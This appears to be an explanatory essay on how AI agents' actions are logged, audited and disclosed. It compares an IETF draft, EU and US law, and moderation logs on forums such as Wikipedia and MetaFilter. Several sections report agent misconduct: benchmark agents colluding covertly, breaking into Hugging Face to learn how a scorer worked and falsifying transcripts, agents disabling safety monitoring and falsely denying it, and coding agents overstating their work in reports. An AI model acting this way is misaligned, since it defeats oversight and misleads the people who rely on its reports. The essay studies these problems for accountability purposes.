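Vendors log agents' actions in their own formats, which makes it hard to compare agents. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026), of the company CyberSecAI, proposes a common format. Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF hasn't endorsed it, and it was due to expire on 29 September 2026 unless Sharif renewed it. The draft therefore shows what a log entry could contain, but it isn't evidence of what operators record now.

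Each entry has 11 mandatory fields:

| What the reader can learn | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|
| Which entry this is, and when the action happened | Entry number, time |
| Who acted | The agent's identifier, its software version |
| Which run the action belongs to | Session number |
| What happened | Type of action, details, outcome |
| How thoroughly anyone has verified the agent's identity | A "trust level" from L0 to L4 |
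| What came just before | The previous entry's number, and a code that helps reveal alterations |

The seven types of action include using a tool, making a decision, delegating work to another agent and escalating a matter to a person. The possible outcomes are success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. Because the software version must be recorded, a reader could compare an agent's behaviour before and after an update.

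The optional fields can hold some information missing from the older records. A decision can include a reference to the policy behind it, so readers would not have to guess, as they do with Reddit's logs. If a person overrides the agent, the entry can give the person's role, their reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken, so readers could see what the override prevented.

The draft covers approvals less well because it has no entry type for them. If the shop's agent asked a person for permission forty times and the person refused once, the log could show forty escalations and one refusal, but readers might have to infer the 39 approvals from what the agent did next.

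The biggest difference from Wikipedia's edit history is that the draft forbids storing the agent's raw inputs and outputs in the log. Instead, the entry holds a hash of each, which is a short code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can read the text back from it. The shop's mistake would look something like this:

> 3 March 2026, 14:07:12. Support agent, version 2.1.0. Tool call: cancel_order. Parameters: 5d41c0… Outcome: success.

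This entry is more precise than the moderation-log version but less helpful to someone looking for the mistake, because it omits the order number. "Success" means only that the cancellation went through. A manager who already suspects order 2057 could compute the code for that request and check whether it matches. The code also protects privacy less than it seems, because anyone who knows how the shop writes its requests could try every order number until one matched.

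An operator may keep the original text in a separate system with restricted access, linked to the log by entry number. The draft recommends keeping log entries for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, but sets no period for the original text. If the shop deleted the text after a week, the log would still show that an order had been cancelled, but would be little help in finding out why.

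Sharif's example is a payment agent that handles a transfer of £500. The log shows that the agent checked the recipient against a sanctions list, got the result "clear" and approved the transfer under a named policy with a confidence of 0.97. An auditor can confirm that the check came before the approval, which a payment company may well have to prove. The entry also records that the agent considered two alternatives, but not what they were. An investigator can use this format to check whether the agent followed a procedure, but needs the transcript to investigate its reasons.

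### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. The shop's agent probably isn't high-risk, so these requirements wouldn't apply to it.

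The Act leaves the contents of the log largely to the designer. It lists specific items only for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. These systems must record, for example, when each use began and ended. National authorities can request logs from a provider, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them.

Sharif's draft says these duties begin on 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so operators shouldn't rely on the draft's date. The draft also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, but it comes from Articles 19 and 26.

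American states have concentrated on incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

The threshold is high. Most incidents that count involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Lawyers could argue either way about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because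 they were in a test, but it was a test of hacking rather than deception.

New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours from 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

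A 72-hour deadline is realistic only if the developer can work out what happened in that time. A small developer could read one transcript in an afternoon, but the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had far more material than people could read.

### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an AI system must break into software by using a particular weakness. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the target program couldn't be broken into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those later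 took part in the attack.

OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' activity, but this didn't stop the attack. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, the company's own account shows that an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, but testing continued. By contrast, the vandal on Wikipedia stopped because the volunteers who read the edits could alert someone with the power to block.

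OpenAI took at least a week from the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so.

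An agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues discussed might have shortened this delay by showing Hugging Face whose agents it was dealing with. But an agent that breaks into a system may not present its identifier, especially if it is using someone else's credentials, so identifiers probably work best for agents that behave as intended.

Hugging Face used its own records to reconstruct about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. These records are valuable because OpenAI didn't control their source, but they couldn't show what the agents were trying to achieve. Early accounts described the motive as theft. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that the models had decided to steal the answers to get a high score.

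The transcripts suggest a different motive. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in a forbidden way. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around.

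This is an extreme version of the problem with public records used to judge people. The agents expected a reader, and many tried to shape what that reader would see. The researchers found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale.

### What the investigators received

On 28 July 2026, METR published a list of the access that outside investigators would need after an incident like this. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then went to OpenAI's offices. The table compares METR's list, as The Decoder describes it, with the access Wijk and colleagues had.

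| What METR wanted investigators to have | What the three researchers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little of the activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
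| Searches of the training data | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

The transcripts came in two batches. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a reasonable way to find attackers but a poor way to learn what the other agents did, because it leaves out those that read the messages and did nothing suspicious. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for any contact with the main message board. Some of these overlapped with the first batch.

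The researchers also received a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and used it to check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Bhattacharya and colleagues checked Reddit's logs against a second record in much the same way.

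The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, a basic detail that even Lemmy's log includes for every ban. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct the times with the hours and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved, and the estimates were reasonably accurate. Still, the order of events is important evidence when hundreds of agents are copying ideas from one another, and a time on each entry is easy to record.

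### When only an AI can read the log

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers used AI agents to do most of the reading, with OpenAI credits worth an estimated $400,000. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned that relying on AI agents could weaken the findings.

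The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and in which they often buried the most important findings. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also missed some falsified passages, so the true share of affected transcripts is probably above 7%.

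The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI reader to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the agent look worse than it was, because the other agents had approved the plan.

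These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that the model had lied to them, but they acknowledge that they might not have noticed. One precaution would be to use a second model from a different developer, though it might make similar mistakes. Investigators could also plant known misconduct in a few transcripts and estimate the AI readers' recall from how often they find it.

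The researchers believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read this much material in six days. When a log is too long for people to read, they depend on whatever reads it for them, even if the log is complete. This seems a more serious limitation than the missing 10% of the activity.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested one of the seven, about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. It also set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either of these, and it did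 not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another attack.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. The researchers state on the first page that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers cannot check this, though the researchers did see the unredacted transcripts.

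Critics objected that an investigation on these terms wasn't independent. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that can bring in outside experts such as METR.

Wijk and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this concern affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also consider the investigation a good precedent, because OpenAI answered questions openly and twice invited them back to look at more data.

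The critics seem right about the terms, but the findings still have some value. The report is unflattering to OpenAI, and the researchers were open about the gaps in their evidence. The limits on scope matter more than the redactions, because the public learned much about what the agents did over one week but very little about how OpenAI had trained them to behave this way, or whether its managers should have stopped them sooner.

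In Bovens's terms, the researchers could ask questions and pass judgement but not impose consequences. Germany's Federal Office of Justice could fine Facebook over its transparency report because a law required the report and set a standard for it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that nothing required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

Senator Josh Hawley later opened an investigation and, The Next Web reports, sent OpenAI 16 questions. He also demanded internal records on the company's policies and on how it had dealt with misbehaving agents, all by 1 October 2026. At a hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September, METR's president told senators that policymakers needed factual information about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A company can decline a researcher's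 request for the remaining transcripts, but a Senate committee is harder to refuse because it can issue subpoenas.

### Incidents that came out months later

In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

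A delay like this can have two causes, which need different remedies. A developer that takes months to notice a breach needs better monitoring or more people reading the logs, while one that notices early but doesn't tell the system's owner needs a stronger duty to notify. To tell these apart, outsiders would need the dates when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told those affected. Similar dates in the EU's moderation database let researchers measure how late X filed its statements.

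California's and New York's laws would not necessarily have helped Australia. Developers send their reports to state officials, not to the owner of the system that an agent broke into, and a breach with minor effects may not meet the reporting threshold. Facebook users in the EU have a clearer right to be told that a post of theirs was deleted than the system's owner has to be told about the breach.

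OpenAI had also published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents as of 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Descriptions of individual cases are more informative than a total would be. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so their number is weak evidence of how often its agents misbehave. A developer that looked harder for misconduct could easily publish more cases than a careless one. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents using information from four developers, including OpenAI, and its count also depended on what the companies were willing to share.

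ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in two of the cases OpenAI described in October, agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The false denial shows why asking an agent what it did can't replace a record. But if the agent can also weaken the system that produces the record, the developer may not learn that there is anything to investigate. Two weeks before OpenAI described these cases, METR argued in a post that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as their most sensitive security systems.

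## How much detail should each entry carry?

The investigators at OpenAI had more text than people could read. A reader with only the shop's one-line entry for 3 March has too little information to notice that anything went wrong. Operators can choose a level of detail in between, and their choice affects which mistakes a reader can recognise and how many entries the reader has time for.

### Four records of one cancellation

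The shop could keep four kinds of record. The shortest is a summary that the agent writes at the end of the task:

> The customer asked to cancel her kettle order. I cancelled it and refunded €64.

A list of outside effects covers whatever the agent changed in the world. The shop's order system could produce it without the agent's help:

> Order 2057 (set of glasses): cancelled. Refund: €64. Messages to customer: 1.

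A more detailed record lists each tool call with its parameters, which are the inputs the agent gave the tool:

> 14:06:51. find_orders (customer 8813). Result: 2041, 2057.
> 14:07:12. cancel_order (2057). Result: success.

The full transcript adds the customer's message and the agent's reasoning.

| Record | What a reader learns about 3 March | What a reader can't tell | Private data | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
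| Summary of the task | The agent reported cancelling the kettle | Whether it did | Her request, in brief | Two sentences |
| Outside effects | The agent cancelled the glasses and refunded €64 | What the customer wanted | What she bought | A line or two |
| Tool calls with parameters | The agent searched once, opened neither order and cancelled 2057 | Why it chose 2057 | Her customer number and anything else in the parameters | A few lines |
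| Full transcript | She asked for the kettle, and the agent assumed she meant the newer order | What order 2057 contained | Her name, address and messages | Several pages |

Even the transcript doesn't mention the glasses, so someone reading only that can see that the agent guessed, but not that it guessed wrong. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. All four of the shop's records leave out one kind of information on the review's list, the agent's permissions, so readers can't tell whether the shop allowed the agent to cancel an order without checking with the customer.

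The cheapest record that reveals the mistake takes one line from the customer and one from the order system:

> Request: cancel the kettle. Effect: order 2057 (set of glasses) cancelled.

Staff would still need the tool calls and the transcript to find the cause, but they could look those up for this one case. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) describes an audit trail that links every action to the request that triggered it, which would make the pairing easy to produce. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" that bundles a summary of the plan with the tool calls and hashes of the evidence. They haven't tested it on a working system.

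The gap between the shortest and longest records is much wider for longer tasks. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 recorded sessions of developers using coding agents, which write and test software. The median final report contained four claims, while the average session had about 61 tool calls and 460 turns of transcript.

Storage is probably the smallest concern. A million words of plain text take only a few megabytes, although screenshots need far more. Yu notes that a full audit trail can also reduce an agent's performance. For the shop, privacy and reading time matter more.

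### What Wikipedia's edit summaries leave out

Wikipedia's edit histories record each edit at two levels of detail. A diff shows the exact difference between two versions, and the editor can add a short summary. According to a research proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project tracker for Wikipedia's software, diffs take up too much space for someone browsing a page's history or looking for vandalism. These readers are supposed to use the summaries to decide which diffs to open.

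Šakota, Johnson and colleagues (2024) found in *Edisum* that 46% of edits to the English-language Wikipedia in August 2023 had no edit summary. Anonymous editors left the summary out of 74% of their edits, and even editors with more than 1,000 edits left it out of 38%.

Two of the researchers then judged 100 of the summaries that editors did write, excluding bots' edits and anything connected with reverts. In the ranges below, the low end is the share of summaries that both researchers marked, and the high end is the share that at least one marked.

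| | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Describes what the edit did | 75–86% |
| Explains why | 26–46% |
| Vague or misleading | 23–46% |

Most of the misleading summaries were too vague or covered only part of the edit, so the editors probably weren't trying to deceive anyone. Programmers also leave out information. Earlier research cited in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that about 44% of the messages they attach to their changes omit either what changed or why.

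The researchers also judged whether a language model could have written each part of the summary from the diff alone. It could nearly always describe what changed (96–99% of edits) but seldom explain why (8–28%). For example, where one editor's entire summary was "in 1982", GPT-4 wrote "Added the year of Fidel Castro's speech." Another editor explained that a change followed "feedback given in GA review", a quality check by other editors. GPT-4 described the change well but left out the review, because that information was not in the diff.

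This suggests that software should describe the change, and whoever made it should only have to give the reason. Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project for structured data, already relies almost entirely on automatic summaries, according to *GPT-4 writes better edit summaries than human Wikipedians* (Bayer, 2025). An agent's tool calls are easier to describe automatically than a rewritten paragraph, so an operator has little reason to let the agent write the description.

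### Reason codes or free text

The reason can be free text or a code from a fixed list. Wikipedia's software attaches tags to some edits, for example when somebody edits from a phone or empties a section. Tags cover only a few simple facts, but the software applies them the same way every time, so researchers can count them. Many editors also use canned summaries such as "Fixed typo", which are less reliable because an editor can pick one for an edit that did much more.

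Free text allows more precise reasons but doesn't guarantee them, as Facebook's stock sentences in the EU's moderation database show. Free text is also hard to search. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes researchers investigating why a model had scored unexpectedly low on a hacking test. They read some transcripts and found that the agent had refused to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Some of the refusals contained no obvious keywords, so a word search would have missed them.

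A code for "refused" would have made those cases easy to find, if whoever assigned it had been consistent. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure may not mean the same thing. One shop might use "customer request" only when the customer named an order, while another might use it whenever a customer had written in.

On 3 March the code would have been "customer request", which is accurate but doesn't help find the mistake. A tag that the order system adds automatically, such as "customer has another open order", would be more useful. The agent can't get this tag wrong, whereas a reason code the agent picks is only its own account. A sensible entry might have a few codes for counting, a link to the customer's message, and a sentence of free text for cases that fit none of the codes.

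### What the software recorded and what the agent reports

The shop's transcript can contain three kinds of statement: the order system's record that it cancelled order 2057, the agent's report that it had cancelled the kettle, and the agent's reason, that the customer probably meant her newer order. A log should label these separately, because a reader can check the agent's report against the order system but has nothing to check the reason against. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues as evidence that models' stated reasoning can omit what drove their answers.

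Agents' reports of their own work are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The study also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported when users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the agent's work had achieved.

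Many of these agents had done real work. One sent off a repair to a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the older version, and the new one hadn't started. Another edited the wrong part of a program and described the result as if it had edited the right part. The shop's agent cancelled a real order and reported cancelling a different one. Such reports are hard to doubt because the log does contain a successful action at the right time.

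Smyth and colleagues tested agents on a simpler kind of claim. They gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing program. The agents left at least one file completely unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

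The researchers used the tool calls and their results to determine which files the agents had opened, without interpreting the agents' reasoning. They made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates probably don't apply to a short task like cancelling an order.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Of 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers review, only 1.7% had descriptions badly at odds with the code, though the rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Part of the difference from Yang's 37% comes from what the researchers counted. Yang and colleagues counted a report if a single claim in it was wrong, while Gong and colleagues looked for clear mismatches, using a score based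 on things like length and the types of file mentioned. That score missed almost half of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample. An operator who wants to know how often its agent's summaries are accurate therefore has to decide first how wrong a summary must be to count as inaccurate.

Agents' reports may be least reliable when the agents depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each agent's stated plan, its tool calls and its final report. When agents kept to the plan, their reports tended to match what they had done. The further they departed from it, the more their reports resembled the plan. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading or writing a file, so it can't show whether particular statements were false. But the shop's agent fits the pattern, because its report matched its plan rather than its actions.

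A step-by-step log has the same weakness if the agent writes the steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent to order food online. One participant trusted a log entry that listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The list of outside effects should therefore come from the cart or the shop's order system, not from the agent's description.

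An operator who wants the agent to write summaries should probably ask for one after each important action. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual changes precisely but were worse than people at summarising a whole pull request.

### How many entries does someone have to read?

A busy shop can't check every entry by hand, so a reviewer might read a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the entries is faulty and the reviewer reads *n* of them. The chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

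$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one entry in 1,000 is faulty, reading 1,000 entries gives only a 63% chance of finding a fault. A 95% chance takes about 3,000. These numbers barely depend on the log's length, provided it is much longer than the sample.

The level of detail determines how long the entries take to read. Reading 3,000 short entries at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours, while reading 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 500 hours.

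But the formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every fault. If they recognise only a share *r*, *p* becomes *rp*. A reviewer who notices 60% of faults has an 83% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 entries, not 95%. With entries like "Cancelled order 2057. Reason: customer request", *r* is close to zero for the shop's mistake, and no sample is large enough. Pairing the request with its effect adds a few seconds of reading per entry and makes this mistake obvious.

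Random sampling also gives a wrong answer about opening hours the same chance of review as a wrong refund. The shop could instead have software flag consequential actions for a person to read. There may be few enough to read them all. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

Suppose the shop has 100,000 entries, of which 100 are faulty, and flags 1,000 cancellations and refunds, including 50 of the faulty entries. One flagged entry in 20 is faulty, so a reviewer who reads 59 of them has a 95% chance of finding a fault. Reading all 1,000 could reveal 50 faults, whereas 1,000 random entries would contain about one.

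The remaining 50 faults are now harder to find because they are spread over 99,000 unflagged entries. The shop still needs to sample some of these entries at random to learn what its flags miss, and it would have to review about 5,900 for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. It should also flag requests that led to nothing, because an ignored request leaves no action to flag.

### What AI reviewers add and miss

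An AI reviewer can read every entry, and it does much better with good instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the records of their work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of its accusations were right. They then gave the same model a procedure, based on the kinds of error they had seen, that required it to check each claim against the record and cite evidence. With this procedure, it found 87%, and 91% of its accusations were right. In one case, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the reviewer using the procedure found that users had to click a "Load more" button.

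That 91% would fall sharply in a log with few faults. About one claim in five was faulty in this test, and the reviewer flagged about 2.2% of the sound ones. At the same error rates, it would catch 87 of the 100 faults in the shop's 100,000 entries but also flag about 2,240 sound entries, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

It would still save a lot of work. A person could check all the flagged entries in about 19 hours and confirm up to 87 faults, while 25 hours of reading entries at random would turn up about three. But the 13 faults that the AI missed would be very hard to find, because a person would have to read about 22,500 unflagged entries for a 95% chance of seeing one.

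An AI reviewer's misses may also follow a pattern. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether the log supported agents' claims. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. One unsupported claim in the sample was "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched the test files but never run a test. Some of the AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation were similarly lenient.

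Finding a questionable decision is harder than checking a stated claim. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the records of real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected, and asked them to identify the decision that needed checking. None scored above 0.52 out of 1, although newer models may do better. Seven of the eight improved when the researchers grouped the record by task and put each request next to the agent's actions and response. Ordinary software did the grouping, so an operator could add this step without relying on another model's judgement.

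Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. They found errors faster than with the standard display, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The test was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Across the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The shop might therefore show its reviewers the customer's request and the cancelled goods first, and the agent's reasoning only if they ask for it.

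## Who should be able to read an agent's log?

The shop's staff can read the customer's message about the kettle because she sent it to the shop. She had no reason to expect that journalists or other shops would read it. But if only staff can read the log, the shop alone decides whether its agent's mistakes matter. Online communities have argued for years about who should be able to read their moderation logs, and they have tried several policies.

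### The case against a public log

Hacker News, a technology forum, doesn't publish a moderation log. Its moderator dang doubts that a log can create trust and also has practical objections. Moderators try to do only what they could defend to most of the community, but the reasons for their actions aren't always obvious. Some readers accuse them of manipulation or secret political sympathies, and answering these accusations takes more energy than anything else in the job. The users who argue most about moderation are also the least likely to accept an explanation, so dang sees little sense in giving them "more material to work with".

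Instead, dang offers to answer questions about any specific decision. One user objected that this fails if the moderators decide not to answer or let a question get lost in their inbox. dang denied doing this and mentioned 44 emails waiting for a reply, a number that rose to 47 while dang was writing the comment. dang had also spent much of the day explaining decisions in that discussion.

The backlog supports dang's point about the workload, but it also supports the user's, since people get an answer only if somebody has time to write it. People also can't ask about a decision they never noticed, and on Reddit that would exclude a large share of what moderators do.

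When dang made the case again some years later, a critic compared the forum to an airline that withholds its safety records or a restaurant that hides its hygiene inspections. Others replied that far less is at stake on a forum, and that its moderators apply subjective rules to a community people choose to join. That seems a fair defence of Hacker News, but it is a weak one for the shop, because whether the agent cancelled the right order is a question of fact. An agent that screens job applicants is even more like the airline, since applicants may not know it exists and can't easily go elsewhere.

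The workload objection also came up in *Public moderation logs*, where a forum moderator, riking, proposed a public list of deletions for the forum software Discourse. Each entry would show the deleted post, its author, any complaints about it and the moderator responsible. One critic had moderated a site where users could see which posts had been deleted and why. The critic said most deletions there were "bycatch", posts that moderators removed to stop an argument from spreading. Giving reasons took so much effort that the site needed more moderators, who burned out and needed replacing. The moderators also had to write rules to keep their decisions consistent. That made more work for them, but users might consider the written rules the main benefit, given how many unstated rules Juneja's team found on Reddit.

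The staff of Choice of Games, a publisher of interactive fiction, rejected a log of moderators' actions for a different reason. They wrote in *In Response to Recent Concerns* that any post they deleted would "effectively exist forever in that log". A user complained that people whom moderators had banned unfairly couldn't prove it, because their posts were gone. The staff and the user both treated a log of actions as an archive of posts. A log can record when a moderator deleted a post and under which rule, without repeating the post, and a few people can keep access to the text in case of an appeal.

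Keeping the text out of public view also helps because a site can't control how others present a record once it is published. Hacker News had to remove user-flagged posts from its public data feed because other websites were displaying them as ordinary posts, as dang explains in a comment quoted by Willison (2024).

### Sites that publish

Lemmy links to its moderation log at the bottom of the page. PieFed, which is similar software, lets each server keep its log private, according to a discussion between okwhateverdude and wjs018, and at least one server does.

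One Lemmy dispute shows how a public log can do both good and harm. In May 2024 a moderator who also ran a news site deleted a comment that criticised the headline of one of his articles. The deletion appeared in the log, and he later stepped down as moderator, according to a summary by NotSoMewwo. The commenter argued that the moderator's conduct showed he was willing to abuse the role over something minor. NotSoMewwo also writes that the commenter went on to bring up the incident whenever anybody linked to the news site. The log may have helped to hold the moderator to account, though the summary doesn't establish why he left. It also helped the commenter keep a grievance going long after the moderator had stepped down, much as dang feared.

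MetaFilter, a community weblog started in 1999, has had a milder experience. It introduced a log of moderators' comments and post deletions in 2025, and a member, Klipspringer, built a searchable archive of it. The *MeFi mod log archive* has 1,120 entries for that year. Some include a full explanation, but in many the reason is just "Double", meaning that somebody had already posted the link, and in one it is "yup". dang is right that readers need more explanation than such entries provide.

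Klipspringer later noticed that the log had stopped listing deleted posts and asked why. A staff member ran some tests and found that the log was also wrongly announcing that an old post had just been deleted. The site's developer fixed the problem. Staff might not otherwise have found it for months, because they don't need the public log to know what they have deleted.

A record of deletions can also make a site look stricter than it is. In *Deletion Trend Report?* (2025), a MetaFilter moderator reported that the percentage of comments deleted had fallen, but moderators were leaving more notes about deletions because members had asked for them. Members might therefore have thought deletions were rising. One member pointed out that the figures also included comments by people who had asked the site to erase their accounts. Another suggested recording the type of each deletion, which would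 have distinguished those deletions from the rest.

MetaFilter's log doesn't seem to have overwhelmed its moderators, but they are paid contractors, and volunteers might not cope as well. Members can also send complaints to a Moderation Oversight Committee, which works with the moderators involved and can take a case to the site's board. The committee publishes some anonymised details of the complaints, according to MetaFilter's complaint form.

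Other communities publish only part of the record. Boing Boing's forum switched to a cleaned-up log of significant actions, which omits routine ones such as spam removal. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual Report of the OSMF Talk-List Moderators* (2025) describes what five moderators did on two mailing lists and three forum channels. It leaves out spam and routine reminders. It also leaves out complaints the moderators decided not to act on, because they keep no record of them. A member who suspects that the moderators ignore complaints about their own friends therefore can't use the report to check.

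### Should the log name moderators?

In 2025 tech.lgbt, a server on the social network Mastodon, published a survey about what moderators should disclose. One person collected the 145 responses through a Mastodon account over about a month. People who answer such a survey probably care more about moderation than most users do, so the results are useful for learning the arguments but not for estimating opinion across Mastodon.

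Respondents strongly favoured publishing decisions, especially decisions to cut off a whole server, which can separate thousands of people from their contacts. Most wanted to hear about them within a week. They cared more about threats, harassment and hate speech than about spam. But most considered it only somewhat important, or not important, to know which moderator was responsible. One respondent wanted moderators to have "some degree of (collective) accountability", while another praised MetaFilter because specific people there sign off on their decisions.

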